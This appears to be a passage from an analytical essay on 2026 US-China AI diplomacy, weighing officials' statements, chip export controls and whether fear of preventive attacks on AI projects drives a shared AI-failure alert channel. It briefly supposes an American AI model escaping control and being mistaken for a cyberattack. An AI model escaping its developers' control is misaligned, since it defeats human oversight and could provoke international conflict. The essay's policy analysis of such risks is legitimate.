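Trump has weakened the American assurances. When the two presidents agreed on the alert system at the White House in September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, the Straits Times reported. He has also repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on the day of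 the Shenzhen meeting he opposed global rules that could constrain the technology.

These remarks are also just talk. But a president who wanted to calm Beijing would have no reason to make them, so a Chinese analyst could reasonably take them more seriously than Bessent's speech. They show that the American government might not force companies to be careful. They are weaker evidence that American AI is out of control, because a company can control its models even if no law requires it to.

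Talk about winning raises the other fear. In May, Bessent called keeping the lead over China "of utmost importance". In November he said American laboratories had to stay ahead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese users rent in foreign data centres. In September, three American agencies had accused six Chinese firms of stealing the output of American models and said the Chinese government probably knew. China called the accusation groundless.

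Bessent argues that competition has nothing to do with an agreement to keep a person involved in military operations. He is partly right, since two rivals can both want to avoid a war that a machine starts. But chip restrictions cost American companies sales, so they are a more convincing sign of Washington's priorities than a statement about shared risks. A Chinese official could believe everything Bessent said about human judgment and still conclude that Americans intend to use well-controlled AI to stay ahead of China.

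China has also sent conflicting signals. Xi's language about human control has been more consistent than Trump's, but Beijing objects to safety measures that could stop it from catching up, according to Lim and Kok. American officials can therefore suspect that China favours restraint mainly where it would slow the United States.

### Is fear of attack a documented motive?

Fear of preventive attack could explain why two rivals would set up a channel for admitting AI failures, but this is still an inference. The officials quoted above gave other reasons. Bessent cited hackers and other non-state actors in May, and shared risks and misunderstanding in November. The May report on preparations for the Beijing summit cited alarm over Mythos. China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing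 AI* (2026).

"Misunderstanding" comes closest. If China mistook an escaped American model for an American cyberattack, it might retaliate, and the channel is well suited to preventing that. But an alert system does little to reassure a rival considering a preventive attack on a project that has not yet gone wrong.

Bessent also said that China wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead. If so, China may be trying to slow the United States to ease its own fear of domination. But Bessent had an obvious interest in saying this, because it let him present the talks as proof that his government's policy was working.

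The form of the talks is some further evidence that the governments do not expect sabotage or air strikes. Economic officials have led the talks alongside tariff negotiations, whereas a government that expected such attacks would more naturally send defence officials. It might also ask for the promise Mazarr recommends, that neither side will attack the other's AI projects. The published outcomes of the September and November summits include no such promise.

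The lack of any public mention of preventive attack is much weaker evidence. A government that feared one would rarely say so, because admitting it would make the government look vulnerable and might give its rival the idea. Suppose an observer estimates a 30 per cent chance that this fear is a serious motive, and thinks officials who had it would admit it publicly only one time in ten. Their silence then lowers the estimate only to 28 per cent. Intelligence assessments or minutes of the officials' own meetings would be far more informative, and historians have such records for the American nuclear locks.
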